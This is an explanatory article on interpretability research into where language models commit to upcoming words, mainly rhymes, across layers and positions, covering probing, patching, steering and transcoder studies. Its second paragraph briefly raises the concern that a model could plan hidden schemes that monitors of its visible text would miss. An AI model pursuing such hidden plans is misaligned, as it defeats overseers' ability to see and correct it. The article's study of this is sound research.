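# Where and when language models commit to upcoming content across layers and token positions

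## What commitment means and how it is located

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word, or a mark such as a comma or a line break. Each step only has to produce the next token, yet the finished text often seems to require foresight. For example, a line of verse leads smoothly into its rhyme, or the article "an" appears just before "accountant". Researchers who study the insides of these models have therefore asked whether the later word was in some sense already present in the model when it wrote the earlier ones. Commitment is the point after which the upcoming content is stable and later computation does not reverse it. Locating commitment means identifying the token and the depth in the network at which that point occurs.

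Interest in commitment is partly practical. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) note in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a model that can plan without writing the plan down could pursue a scheme that people monitoring its text would miss.

### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The layers then revise that vector in order, from the bottom of the stack to the top, and the vector as it stands at one token after one layer is the hidden state. Each layer makes two contributions. Its attention heads compare the current position with itself and with earlier ones, weight each by relevance, and bring over a mixture of what those positions hold. A feed-forward network, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then transforms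 the result at each position separately. Both parts add their output to what was there before. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified:

h(ℓ, i) = h(ℓ−1, i) + attention(ℓ, i) + MLP(ℓ, i)

Here ℓ counts layers and i counts token positions. The hidden state, also called the residual stream, is a running sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added at that position. Whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them adds something that cancels it.

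The next token depends directly only on the final layer's hidden state at the last position. *VISIT* (2023) describes how the model normalises this state and multiplies it by a decoding matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. The model then picks the most likely token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling), appends it to the text, and runs its layers again for the new position.

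### The grid of positions and layers

Most research on commitment uses rhymed couplets. For example, Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, give models the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," followed by a line break. A suitable second line is "and hoped that dawn would end the night." Each hidden state has its own cell in a grid, with the tokens side by side and the layers stacked above each token. The table shows such a grid for a toy model with four layers and marks how one state, X, connects to the others.

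| Layer | fright | comma | newline | and | hoped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (top) | – | – | can receive from X | can receive from X | can receive from X |
| 3 | – | – | can receive from X | can receive from X | can receive from X |
| 2 | – | – | **X** | – | – |
| 1 | can feed X | can feed X | can feed X | – | – |
| 0 (the token itself) | can feed X | can feed X | can feed X | – | – |

The pattern follows from the attention rule. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) specifies that heads read the states of the layer below only at the current and preceding positions. *Sightline* (2026) builds its theory on the fact that only attention carries information from one token to another, though some hybrid models add other layers that do so too. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes two axes of flow, a vertical one along the residual stream and a horizontal one along the tokens. Information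 therefore moves only up and to the right, and each move to the right also takes it up a layer. The model never revises the states at earlier positions, so the newline's states stay fixed while it writes the second line.

The question "when does the model commit?" can refer to token position or to depth in the network. For example, a rhyme could form at the newline, early in the text, but only in the upper half of the layers, late in the computation. Position and depth also constrain each other. If the rhyme first appears at the newline in layer 30, it is available to the second line's tokens only from layer 31 upwards. It can influence lower layers only through the tokens the model emits, because each of these is processed from layer 0.

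Depth is easier to compare between models as a fraction of the total number of layers. Ma and Rui count 64 layers in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, 62 in Google's Gemma-3-27B and 80 in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, so layer 32 is halfway up Qwen3-32B but two fifths of the way up the Llama model. Sion (2026) cautions in *Before the Choice* that layers index successive transformations, and that a profile across them, unlike a neural recording, does not show a process unfolding in time.

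### Four claims about one couplet

Suppose a model has read the first line and has reached the newline, eight tokens before "night". Four things might be true of the hidden state there. The rhyme may be decodable, meaning that a trained probe can recover "night", or at least the family of words that rhyme with it, from the state. The state may be causally effective, meaning that replacing it makes the second line end on a different rhyme. It may shape the words in between, so that the model writes "dawn would end the" because "night" is coming. Finally, the rhyme may be settled, meaning that nothing the model computes afterwards will change it.

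Decodability is the weakest of these. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, even though the task requires no planning. Ma and Rui say a state holds a "planning-compatible representation" if the rhyme word can be decoded from it much better than from other positions, but they call it a "causally active planning site" only if replacing it redirects the rhyme.

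A representation can cause a later word without shaping the words that lead up to it, so the literature distinguishes forward from backward planning. In Hanna and Ameisen's definition, a model plans forward if an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce it somewhere beyond the next token. It plans backward if the same representation also causes the model to write a context that licenses the word. Their example is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A representation of Austin may already be present at the token "Texas", and removing it may stop the model from writing "Austin". That would be forward planning but hardly backward planning, since "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the earlier words do change. Gemma2 9B wrote a line that began "Soaring above" and ended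 "where true joy will sing". When they pushed the model towards rhymes in -ight, it wrote "bathed in a golden light" instead, and the line differed from the third word on.

The alternative to both is improvisation, in which the model chooses the rhyme only when it reaches the last word of the line. A transformer can do this very well. At that position, its attention heads can attend to "fright" earlier in the text and raise the scores of words that rhyme with it and fit the sentence so far, so a good rhyme is not evidence of planning.

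Research groups use different criteria for planning. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, require that suppressing the early representation change the next token, change at least one intermediate token, and remove the planned word from the output. Maar and colleagues also count shifts in the probabilities of the intermediate tokens. A plan that only changes the probability of a mid-line word could therefore count as planning for Maar and colleagues but not for Nainani, Watts and colleagues, so some of the disagreement about which models plan may come from the difference in criteria.

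"Settled" needs the most careful definition, because a researcher can always change the rhyme by intervening at the last moment. It is more useful to call an outcome settled when the model's own remaining computation will not change it. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this exact for yes-or-no questions. It defines commitment time as the first token at which the model's preference agrees with its eventual answer, exceeds a fixed margin, and does not flip before the answer appears. This definition can be applied only after seeing the whole text, and it does not establish that the preference causes the answer. When Zhang and colleagues altered hidden states directly, they could shift the measured preference but could not reliably flip the answer that the model went on to write.

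### Reading hidden states

The simplest instrument is the linear probe, a small classifier that takes one hidden state h and returns a probability for each candidate word:

p = softmax(W·h + b)

Training adjusts the matrix W and the vector b to raise the probability of the correct words on examples with known answers. Ma and Rui trained probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 others. They labelled each couplet with the rhyme word the model itself wrote. They fitted a separate probe for each combination of layer and position they examined, so each combination has its own accuracy.

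High accuracy shows that a simple formula can extract the information from the model's state, but not that the model uses it. A flexible probe may also have memorised its labels, or may compute the answer from other information in the state. This last risk is acute in couplets, because a probe can predict "night" from a state that merely records "fright", which is in the prompt. Ma and Rui therefore put little weight on any single accuracy and instead test whether probes at the newline do better than probes at the words that follow it. Sion met a related problem when trying to decode the path that a model had not chosen in a symbolic environment, because identifying the chosen path could reveal the other by elimination.

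Another way of reading needs no training. The model already has a procedure for turning its top hidden state into word probabilities, and one can apply the same procedure lower down:

p(ℓ, i) = softmax(D·norm(h(ℓ, i)))

The logit lens applies the model's decoding matrix, D, to the hidden state at an intermediate layer to get scores over the vocabulary. To follow a choice between two answers through the layers, *Hidden Commitment* (2026) subtracts the log-probability of one answer's first token from that of the other and looks for the layer where a gap opens. The onset layer depends heavily on the measure used. Over 30 items, the median onset was layer 4.5 for this vocabulary margin and layer 11 for the internal signal that the study had identified with commitment. The study sensibly interprets this difference as evidence that its commitment signal lies downstream of where the preference first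 arises.

The logit lens has two weaknesses for locating commitment. Its decoding matrix suits the top layer, and middle layers may hold the same content in another form. A variant called the tuned lens addresses this by learning a separate translation for each layer. The more serious weakness is that the lens shows what a state would contribute to the next token. At the newline the next token is "and", so a planned "night" could be present in the state and used eight tokens later without ranking near the top of the lens's list.

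### Changing hidden states

Testing whether an internal state affects a model's output requires changing it, and activation patching does this by replacing it with a state from another run of the model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal states, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwriting one state with the corresponding saved state. They measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeat this for every layer and position of interest.

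The choice of prompts determines which parts of the model the experiment finds. The Louvre and Colosseum prompts differ in the landmark but are both in English, so patching between them finds the parts that process the landmark but not those that detect the language. Patching between the Colosseum prompt and an Italian translation of it would find the parts that detect the language, but might miss those that recall facts.

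The direction of patching also matters. Putting a state from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting a corrupted state into an intact run tests whether the original state was necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not interchangeable. If the output needs both A and B, restoring A alone doesn't bring the output back, even though A is essential. If either one is enough, corrupting A alone doesn't change the output, even though A was helping to produce it.

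The scale of measurement affects whether commitment looks abrupt. Hidden states are sums, so each layer tends to add a certain amount to the logits, and probabilities respond to logits exponentially. In a choice between two words, raising the logit difference from −1 to +1 lifts the probability of the favoured word from 27% to 73%, while raising it from 4 to 6 adds less than two percentage points. A steady build-up across layers can therefore look like a sudden decision when plotted as a probability. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of such overly sharp plots and trust the logit difference most. Counting how many sampled lines use a given rhyme also measures probability, so steep rises or falls in those curves should be read with some caution. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) likewise found that the metric and the method of corruption can change the conclusion.

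Steering adds to a state instead of replacing it. Collect many first lines that rhyme in one way and many that rhyme in another, average the hidden states at the same layer and position within each group, and take the difference:

v = mean h(target rhyme) − mean h(original rhyme)

During generation, the experimenter adds α·v to the state at that one position. Maar and colleagues estimated their vectors from 85 lines per rhyme family and set α to 1.5 because they found that values slightly above 1 worked more consistently. Unlike a single transplant, an averaged vector carries mostly the rhyme, because the topics of the individual lines average out. However, this method needs more data and an arbitrary choice of strength. In any intervention of this kind, the vector may have an effect only because the experimenter inserted it where the model ordinarily reads nothing similar. Ma and Rui list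 this among the open questions about their own patching results.

Steering can also help test whether the words in between lead to the rhyme. Maar and colleagues take a generated second line such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", delete its last word and the whole first line, and let the model fill in the missing word. The model now has no first line to rhyme with, so if it still produces a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance, the rest of the second line must be leading to it. Running the same test on lines written under steering shows whether the intervention changed the earlier words as well as the final one.

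Transcoders give a finer grip. A transcoder is an auxiliary model that learns to imitate one MLP through a layer of units of which only a few are active at a time. Hanna and Ameisen write it in two steps:

z = f(W_enc·h + b_enc)

h′ = W_dec·z + b_dec

The input h is the state entering the MLP, f is a simple nonlinear function, z is the list of unit activations, and h′ is the imitation of the MLP's output. Because so few units fire on any input, many of them respond to something a person can name, such as accounting or a vowel sound, and these units are called features. An experimenter can suppress a feature by setting its activation to zero or to a negative multiple of its original value, or inject one by raising the activation of a feature that belongs to a different word. Hanna and Ameisen did both when they multiplied the original rhyme features by −3 and added those of another couplet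 at 7 times their usual strength.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied rhyming in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They used a more readable stand-in for the model, which the companion methods paper, *Circuit Tracing*, calls a replacement model. They built it from a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, each of which can write to several layers.

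Features can separate "a rhyme in -it" from "the word rabbit", which transplanting a whole state cannot do, but they describe a stand-in for the original model. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their method takes the original model's attention patterns as given without explaining them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that, in a toy model with a known mechanism, these transcoders could match the behaviour but get the pathway wrong, rewriting a deep chain of several steps as a sum of shallow single steps. A layer number taken from such a circuit therefore needs confirmation in the original model, which is why Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on interventions that change the actual output.

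Even then, some results can't be classified. Nainani and colleagues label a case "can't say" when the supposedly planned token already occurs in the prompt, so the feature may just be tracking that occurrence, or when the intervention reduces the output to nonsense.

### Cutting a reasoning text short

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. An experimenter can cut this text off after some number of tokens, append a phrase that prompts for the answer, and record the model's answer. Repeating this at successive points gives a series of forced answers, and the point after which they stop changing is a candidate for the moment of commitment.

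It matters how one reads off the answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that simply letting the model continue greedily from a cut proves nothing. Greedy decoding is deterministic, so the model reproduces the text it wrote before and arrives at the same answer from every point, including the very first token. Their remedy is to score the possible answers without generating any of them. For a partial text ξ, the score S of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and for a yes-or-no question the preference is

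δ(ξ) = S(yes | ξ) − S(no | ξ)

A δ of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 0.88 for "yes", if "yes" and "no" are the only options. Zhang and colleagues define commitment using a margin of 2 in either direction, and call the number of tokens from the point of commitment to the visible answer the lead.

The measurement shows which answer the model would give if it had to stop there. The value of δ can depend on the exact wording of the answers being scored, and an abrupt demand for a verdict may be unlike anything the model would otherwise have written. The remaining reasoning can still matter after δ stabilizes, since it might have overturned the answer if it had gone differently. Preferences also settled on wrong answers in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, so stability does not imply correctness.

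### Fright and fear

Ma and Rui's patching experiment shows how a single number in this literature is measured. They use two prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line, which is "fright" in one and "fear" in the other. They run the "fear" prompt and save the hidden state at "fear" after a given layer. They then run the "fright" prompt and replace the hidden state at "fright" with the saved one at the same layer, leaving the prompt text unchanged. From this altered run, they sample 100 second lines and use a pronouncing dictionary to count how many rhyme with "fear". One line that did was "and hoped that someone would appear". They repeat this layer by layer.

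At the best layer the share of lines with the new rhyme reached 0.90 in Qwen3-32B and 0.96 in Gemma-3-27B.

Any large change to a hidden state might disturb the rhyme, so Ma and Rui ran two controls. They replaced the state at the last word with a vector of zeros in one, and with a state from the same token position in an unrelated sentence about warm weather and singing birds in the other. In both controls, the rate of rhymes with the substitute word stayed near zero at every layer. With about 80 samples per layer, pooled over several word pairs, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval never exceeded 0.17. The contrast with inserting the substitute word's own state is large enough to rule out general damage as the explanation.

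The two peaks still make the result look somewhat stronger than it is. Each is the maximum over more than sixty layers, and 100 samples from one pair of prompts are evidence only about that pair. Averaged over five word pairs, the peak for Qwen3-32B was 0.74, with an interval from 0.55 to 0.93.

The experiment does not show whether the model plans its rhyme in advance. In the lowest layers, the hidden state at "fright" encodes little more than the word itself, so replacing it is nearly the same as changing the word in the prompt, and the rhyme changes as expected. A model that improvises, looking back at the first line only when the rhyme is due, would score just as high. Detecting a plan requires intervening at a position other than the rhyme word's, such as the newline, or checking whether the words leading up to the rhyme also change.

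### Three traps in reading the curves

Boundary tokens such as the newline tend to look informative. The newline's attention heads may gather material from the whole preceding line, including the rhyme word, so a probe can find the rhyme there even if no later computation uses it. Ma and Rui raise this possibility about their own probing results, and their patching experiments support it. In almost every model they tested, swapping the newline's state had almost no effect on the rhyme, even where probes could easily read the rhyme from it. High probe accuracy at a boundary token is therefore little more than a reason to run an intervention there.

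Patching the rhyme word can work in the lower layers and stop working above some layer even if the model has not committed to the rhyme. Attention heads in that layer may have copied the rhyme to the newline. Later tokens then take it from the copy, so a swap at the rhyme word no longer affects them, but the rhyme may still be as open to change as before. Transformers ordinarily move information this way; *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) notes that heads can recover, many layers later, what a model wrote at one position. Patching the suspected destination too helps distinguish a transfer from commitment. In Gemma-3-27B, the effect at the rhyme word drops around layer 30 just as the effect at the newline rises, which points to a transfer. If the effect falls at the source and rises at no other position, commitment becomes a more plausible explanation, provided the experimenter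 has tried the right positions.

Null results can mislead because a model can hold the same information in more than one place. If the rhyme is available both at the newline and at the rhyme word, changing one leaves the other intact, and the second line may still rhyme as before. In the models that respond to steering at the newline, the effect is a little weaker there than at the rhyme word. Maar and colleagues conjecture that this is because some information bypasses the altered newline and comes directly from the unaltered word. Components can also compensate for one another. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that become active when an experimenter disables the usual ones, and cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. Ma and Rui found something similar when they looked for the heads that carry the rhyme to the newline in Gemma-3-27B. Swapping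 the output of any single head had no measurable effect, but swapping five together redirected a large share of the rhymes. A flat curve at one position therefore rules out that position only as the sole carrier of the rhyme. Ruling it out as a carrier altogether would require changing the other candidates at the same time.

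## The newline before a rhymed line: Claude 3.5 Haiku and the tests on small models

The claim that a language model can choose a rhyme before it writes the line rests largely on one set of experiments with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the heading "A rhyming couplet:", the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and a line break. Under greedy decoding, it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that important parts of the computation took place at the newline, before the second line had begun. They had expected the model to improvise, with features for the right sound and subject combining at the last word to favour "rabbit".

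### "Rabbit" and "habit" on the newline

The main tool was the attribution graph, which works backwards from an output word in the replacement model and records how strongly each active feature raised the activity of later features and, ultimately, the word's score. In the graph for "rabbit", features at the token "it" represented rhymes in "eet", "it" and "et". These activated features at the newline for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate-word features then strengthened features at the last position that push the model to output "rabbit".

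The graph describes a stand-in for Haiku, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on Haiku itself. At the newline, they suppressed the features for the planned words or the rhyme sound, or injected different ones, and the probabilities of the final word changed strongly. They then tried an intervention at each token of the prompt in turn, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. This intervention had an effect only at the newline.

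This sweep covers one poem. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are also active only on the newline, so there was nothing to suppress at the other tokens. Injecting "green" gives stronger evidence, because it could have worked at any token but worked only at the newline.

The same features also influenced the words before the rhyme. In the attribution graph for "like", the "rabbit" features on the newline promoted features that fire before comparisons such as "like a". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison. Lindsey and colleagues also resampled the whole line 500 times per intervention and found that its structure changed to suit the new ending. So in this poem the newline features meet the conditions for both forward and backward planning.

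To test the result more widely, they injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended on the injected word in 70% of cases. (70% of 25 is not a whole number, so the figure presumably covers both words in every poem, or 35 of 50.) After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The word "green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so the injection overrode the rhyme. One of their example lines for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

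The 70% figure measures how often Haiku follows a plan that an experimenter inserts. It is less clear how often Haiku forms a plan on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some planned words, or that the model may not always plan.

### Upstream of the word, or next to it

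The newline matters because it lies upstream of the rhyme. A change made there can reach "rabbit" only through attention from later positions, or through the words the model writes in the meantime, and it has to survive for the length of a line. A change made at the last position before the rhyme faces no such test. Suppose an experimenter adds a vector d, at strength s, to the hidden state at that position. If one ignores normalisation and the response of the remaining layers, the score of a word w changes by

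Δlogit(w) ≈ s · (D_w · d)

where D_w is the row of the decoding matrix for w. If d points in roughly the same direction as D_w, the score rises whatever the model had or hadn't planned. Success at an upstream site is therefore evidence of planning, while success right next to the output is just what one would expect from a model that improvises.

This distinction invalidated a reported replication on open models. Éric Jacopin, a researcher at the French company Cosmic AI, repeated the position sweep on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B with public cross-layer transcoders. candle-mi's *Roadmap* (2026), the planning document for Jacopin's software, referred in March to "two successful replications". *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), the paper that followed in April, uses "prolepsis" for a decision that a model makes early and no later layer corrects.

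The models needed help to rhyme. Gemma 2 2B never rhymed when given a single line, but did so 78% of the time after a priming couplet. Jacopin therefore used four-line poems that break off just before the last word. One ends with the lines "She wandered in the dark about," and "And found a hidden passage", and the model has to supply a final word that rhymes with "about".

To find features, Jacopin compared each transcoder feature's output vector (the direction it writes into the residual stream) with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. In Gemma, 287 features matched a clean English word, and Jacopin used a pronouncing dictionary to find 35 rhyme groups among them. Jacopin then suppressed the "out" group and injected "around", one position at a time. The probability of "around" stayed near 5 × 10⁻⁸ at every position except the last, where it rose to 0.457. In Llama, the probability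 of an injected "that" reached 0.777.

The April version called this last position the planning site. In a note added in July 2026, Jacopin withdrew that description. The effective site was the final prompt token, directly before the rhyme, and later experiments had shown that the same intervention did nothing at the newline. The shape of the curve, a single spike on a flat background, had replicated. The paper's appendix had also compared the share of feature pairs that peaked at the final token, 70% in one set, with Anthropic's 70% success rate for injection. These are different quantities, so their agreement is not meaningful.

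### Six methods that failed

Before arriving at this procedure, Jacopin had tried six other ways of redirecting the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, and none of them ever produced the target word:

- injecting the features that fired most strongly on rhyming prompts;
- injecting the features whose output vectors most resembled the target word;
- injecting features that met both conditions at the supposed planning site;
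- holding such features active across several layers;
- adding the average difference between poems with one rhyme and poems with another;
- replacing the whole hidden state with one from a poem that had the target rhyme.

The averaged differences failed in all 2,520 trials, which covered 120 pairs of rhyme groups and seven strengths. Replacing the whole state lowered the score of the model's preferred word by 9.72 logits, a large effect, but some other word always scored highest.

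The April version concluded that planning is invisible without a transcoder, and the July note limits this to the six methods tested. The comparison is still uneven, because the six methods had to make the target the model's most likely word, while the transcoder result only had to raise its probability. The six also injected a new rhyme without suppressing the natural one. Jacopin's own diagnosis lists both differences. The supposed planning site was really the final prompt token, so the failures there don't show whether the newline holds a plan.

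### Three claims, tested separately

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), a September 2026 stress test of the Haiku result, separates three claims: the intervention works at only one position, that position is the newline, and features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line. A model that improvises could satisfy the first claim without the other two, so the case for planning depends on those two.

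The test covers seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, all with base models, which have no instruction tuning. For each combination, Jacopin tried the intervention at every position of one prompt, at eight strengths. The table gives the injected word's probability without intervention and at the best position and strength.

| Model | Transcoder features | Natural or injected rhyme | Without intervention | Best result |
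|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 426,000 | -out | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 524,000 | -ee | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16,000 per layer | -ation | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

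The first claim held for all seven combinations. The effect peaked at the final prompt token in six of them and one token earlier in the seventh. But only the top two rows show an effect that would change what the model writes. In the bottom four, the injected word remains so unlikely that it would never appear in a sample of ordinary size.

One prompt per combination is little evidence, so Jacopin also reanalysed 444 pairs of a prompt and an injected feature from the earlier Gemma and Llama sweeps. In 247 of them, the best position was more than ten times above the background of its own sweep, and in all 247 that position was the final token. The remaining pairs had no detectable peak. The April paper had found only 70% of pairs peaking at the final token because the rest were mostly noise.

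A reviewer of an earlier version objected that a vector pointing at a word will always have its greatest effect right before the output. Jacopin tested this on the three combinations with the largest effects by injecting ten randomly chosen features in place of the rhyme feature. A random feature also promoted its own top token, and did so at the final position in 10 of 10 draws on Gemma, 9 of 10 on Llama and 6 of 10 on Qwen3. The location of the spike is therefore partly a general effect of injecting a feature, not something specific to rhyme.

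In two of the three models, the real rhyme features produced a much larger spike than random features did. The real features reached a probability of 0.48 on Gemma and 0.85 on Llama, while the best random feature brought its own token to only 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.003. On Qwen3 the real feature did only four times better than the best random one, and Jacopin does not count that case as evidence of a specific effect. The procedure also produced no comparable spike in a Gemma model with random or shuffled weights, so the spike depends on something the network has learned.

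### Nothing special at the newline

Each prompt contains three newlines, including one right before the unfinished last line, which corresponds to the site in Haiku. None of the newlines responded to injection at any strength in any of the seven combinations. Across the 444 pairs, injecting at the best newline never raised the word's probability above 3.3 times the background, while the strongest injections at the final token raised it more than a billionfold.

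These sweeps could have missed a plan that used other kinds of features. The features they tested came from a search for output vectors that point at a word, and such features mostly push the model to produce that word immediately. Jacopin therefore examined every feature active at the newlines, at some tokens in the middle of a line and at the final token. A feature counted as plan-like if its output vector pointed at the coming rhyme, for example if its top 20 tokens included at least two words from the rhyme group.

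In Gemma, none of the active features at the newlines were plan-like, compared with 0.28% mid-line. In Llama, the shares were 1.02% at the newlines and 2.06% mid-line. The paper states that the newline rate never exceeded the mid-line rate, but its table shows a slightly higher rate at the newline in three of the five Qwen3 combinations. The largest of these gaps is 0.76% against 0.69%, much smaller than a planning site should show. But the census covers only one prompt per combination, and it still classifies features by their output vectors, so it would miss a plan that those vectors don't directly reveal.

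At the final token, where the interventions work, the rhyme features that Jacopin suppressed were not active. Suppressing an inactive feature only adds a vector pointing away from its word, so Jacopin's sweeps never tested the suppression of an existing plan. In Haiku, by contrast, the suppressed features were active and belonged to the circuit. An earlier analysis mistakenly reported Jacopin's features as active because its code read the transcoder's input from the wrong point in the layer. With the correct input, the activations were exactly zero.

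### Letting the model write the whole line

A prompt that stops one word before the rhyme leaves the model nothing to plan. In a second experiment, Jacopin ended the prompt at the newline after the third line, steered at that newline, and let the model write the entire fourth line. This layout is much closer to that of the Haiku experiment. He tested Gemma with two transcoders, Llama, and the most responsive Qwen3 combination. The 12 prompts were each run with three random seeds under four conditions, with 60 lines generated per run, for a total of 8,640 lines.

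The intervention had a strong effect, but it lasted only one token. On Gemma with the smaller transcoder, the injected word "around" became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and in none without steering. On Llama, the injected word opened 470 of 540 lines. One typical result was "Around the town, she went about," which starts with the injected word but still ends on a rhyme for the third line. Haiku instead put its injected word, "green", at the end of the line.

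Very few lines ended on the injected rhyme:

| Combination | Without steering | With suppression and injection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 426,000 features | 21 of 720 | 38 of 720 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 2.5 million features | 0 of 720 | 0 of 720 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 of 540 | 4 of 540 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0 of 180 | 2 of 180 |

The apparent small success, a rise from 21 to 38 (p = 0.03), depends on lines that merely repeat "around" at the end. Without those, the counts are 17 and 23, a difference well within chance (p = 0.42). Jacopin goes further and argues that steering removed genuine changes of rhyme, because excluding every line that contains "around" reduces the count to zero. That argument is weak because steering had put "around" into 703 of the 720 lines, so the stricter rule leaves only 17 lines in which a change of rhyme could count.

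The main result doesn't depend on this. The experiment could have detected a redirection rate of about 1% to 5% for three of the four combinations and about 6% for the first Gemma combination, all far below Haiku's 70%. The null result for Qwen3 is the least informative, because the injected word appeared in only one of 180 lines and the intervention barely took effect. The intervention clearly took effect on Gemma and Llama without breaking the text, since the share of lines with a word repeated three or more times did not rise significantly.

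The experiment most directly shows that these particular features prompt the model to say a word immediately. It can't rule out that the model stores a plan at the newline in some other form that the injected vector didn't affect.

### Replacing the newline's entire state

Activation patching removes this doubt about the choice of features because it swaps in a complete hidden state that the model produced. Jacopin built pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, where each had a different rhyme word. Jacopin then replaced the newline's state in one poem with the newline's state from the other and let the model write the fourth line. The two states could differ only in information about the rhyme word and what follows from it.

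When Jacopin replaced the state at every layer at once, 11 of 1,260 lines used the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the swap. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Swapping one layer at a time produced 10 such lines. The poem's own rhyme was about as common with the swap (384 lines) as without it (357).

Gemma rhymed in only 20 to 42% of lines on poems of this form, so even a perfect transfer would not have changed every line. It would still have produced roughly 250 to 530 lines with the new rhyme, far more than the eleven observed.

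The newline's state contained some information about the preceding word. The states from the two poems were similar but distinct (cosine similarity as low as 0.925), and after the swap the new line opened with the other poem's rhyme word 33 times, compared with 4 at baseline. In the controls, as expected, replacing a state with itself changed nothing, and swapping states between two poems whose third lines rhymed with each other caused no significant change in the rhyme.

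This is the strongest evidence against a plan at the newline in a small model, but it has two limits. It comes only from Gemma 2 2B, because Llama rhymed in at most 8% of lines on these poems, too rarely for a change to show. The original rhyme word also remained in the prompt, so the swap would miss a plan held at the newline as a second copy. However, Haiku's prompt also kept the original rhyme word, and intervening at the newline was still enough to change how the line ended.

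### Why small models might differ from Haiku

The transcoders could explain the difference. Anthropic's has 30 million features, while the open ones have between 16,000 per layer and 2.5 million in total. Transcoder quality certainly affects the numbers. The best increase in probability varied by more than six orders of magnitude across the seven combinations, and it varied more with the transcoder than with the model. The choice of a single feature matters almost as much. On Qwen3-0.6B, injecting a different feature for the same rhyme changed the increase from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. A test of only one combination could therefore have shown either a dramatic effect or none. But the patching experiment, which used no transcoder, also showed that the newline had no effect in Gemma, so the transcoder can't be the main explanation for that model.

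The same result weakens the otherwise serious objection to how Jacopin found the features. Jacopin searched through output vectors, which finds features that write the word directly, and these work best next to the output. Attribution starts from a word the model has produced and finds whatever contributed to it, including features many tokens earlier. Jacopin says that no attribution tools for these transcoders run on consumer hardware. In a joint 2025 review of circuit research by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that the open Circuit Tracer library covers Gemma 2 2B and supports cross-layer transcoders, so the obstacle may have been Jacopin's single 16-gigabyte graphics card. An attribution graph for one of these poems would be useful.

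Nainani and colleagues gave the "grab it" line to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They selected features by their causal effect on each predicted token and found none that met their criteria for planning. The circuit behind "habit" combined features for sounds with features for compulsion, such as "had to grab", and the features that produced "habit" mattered only at the final token. Part of their procedure also relies on output vectors, so it has some of the same bias. Still, they are a different group using a different method, and they also found improvisation in this small model.

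A lack of instruction tuning is unlikely to account for the whole difference between Claude 3.5 Haiku and the small models. It may account for some of it, because a model that needs two priming lines before it rhymes may have no rhyme to plan. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models rhyme better than their base versions. But the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B still showed no visible plan in the one couplet that Nainani and colleagues examined.

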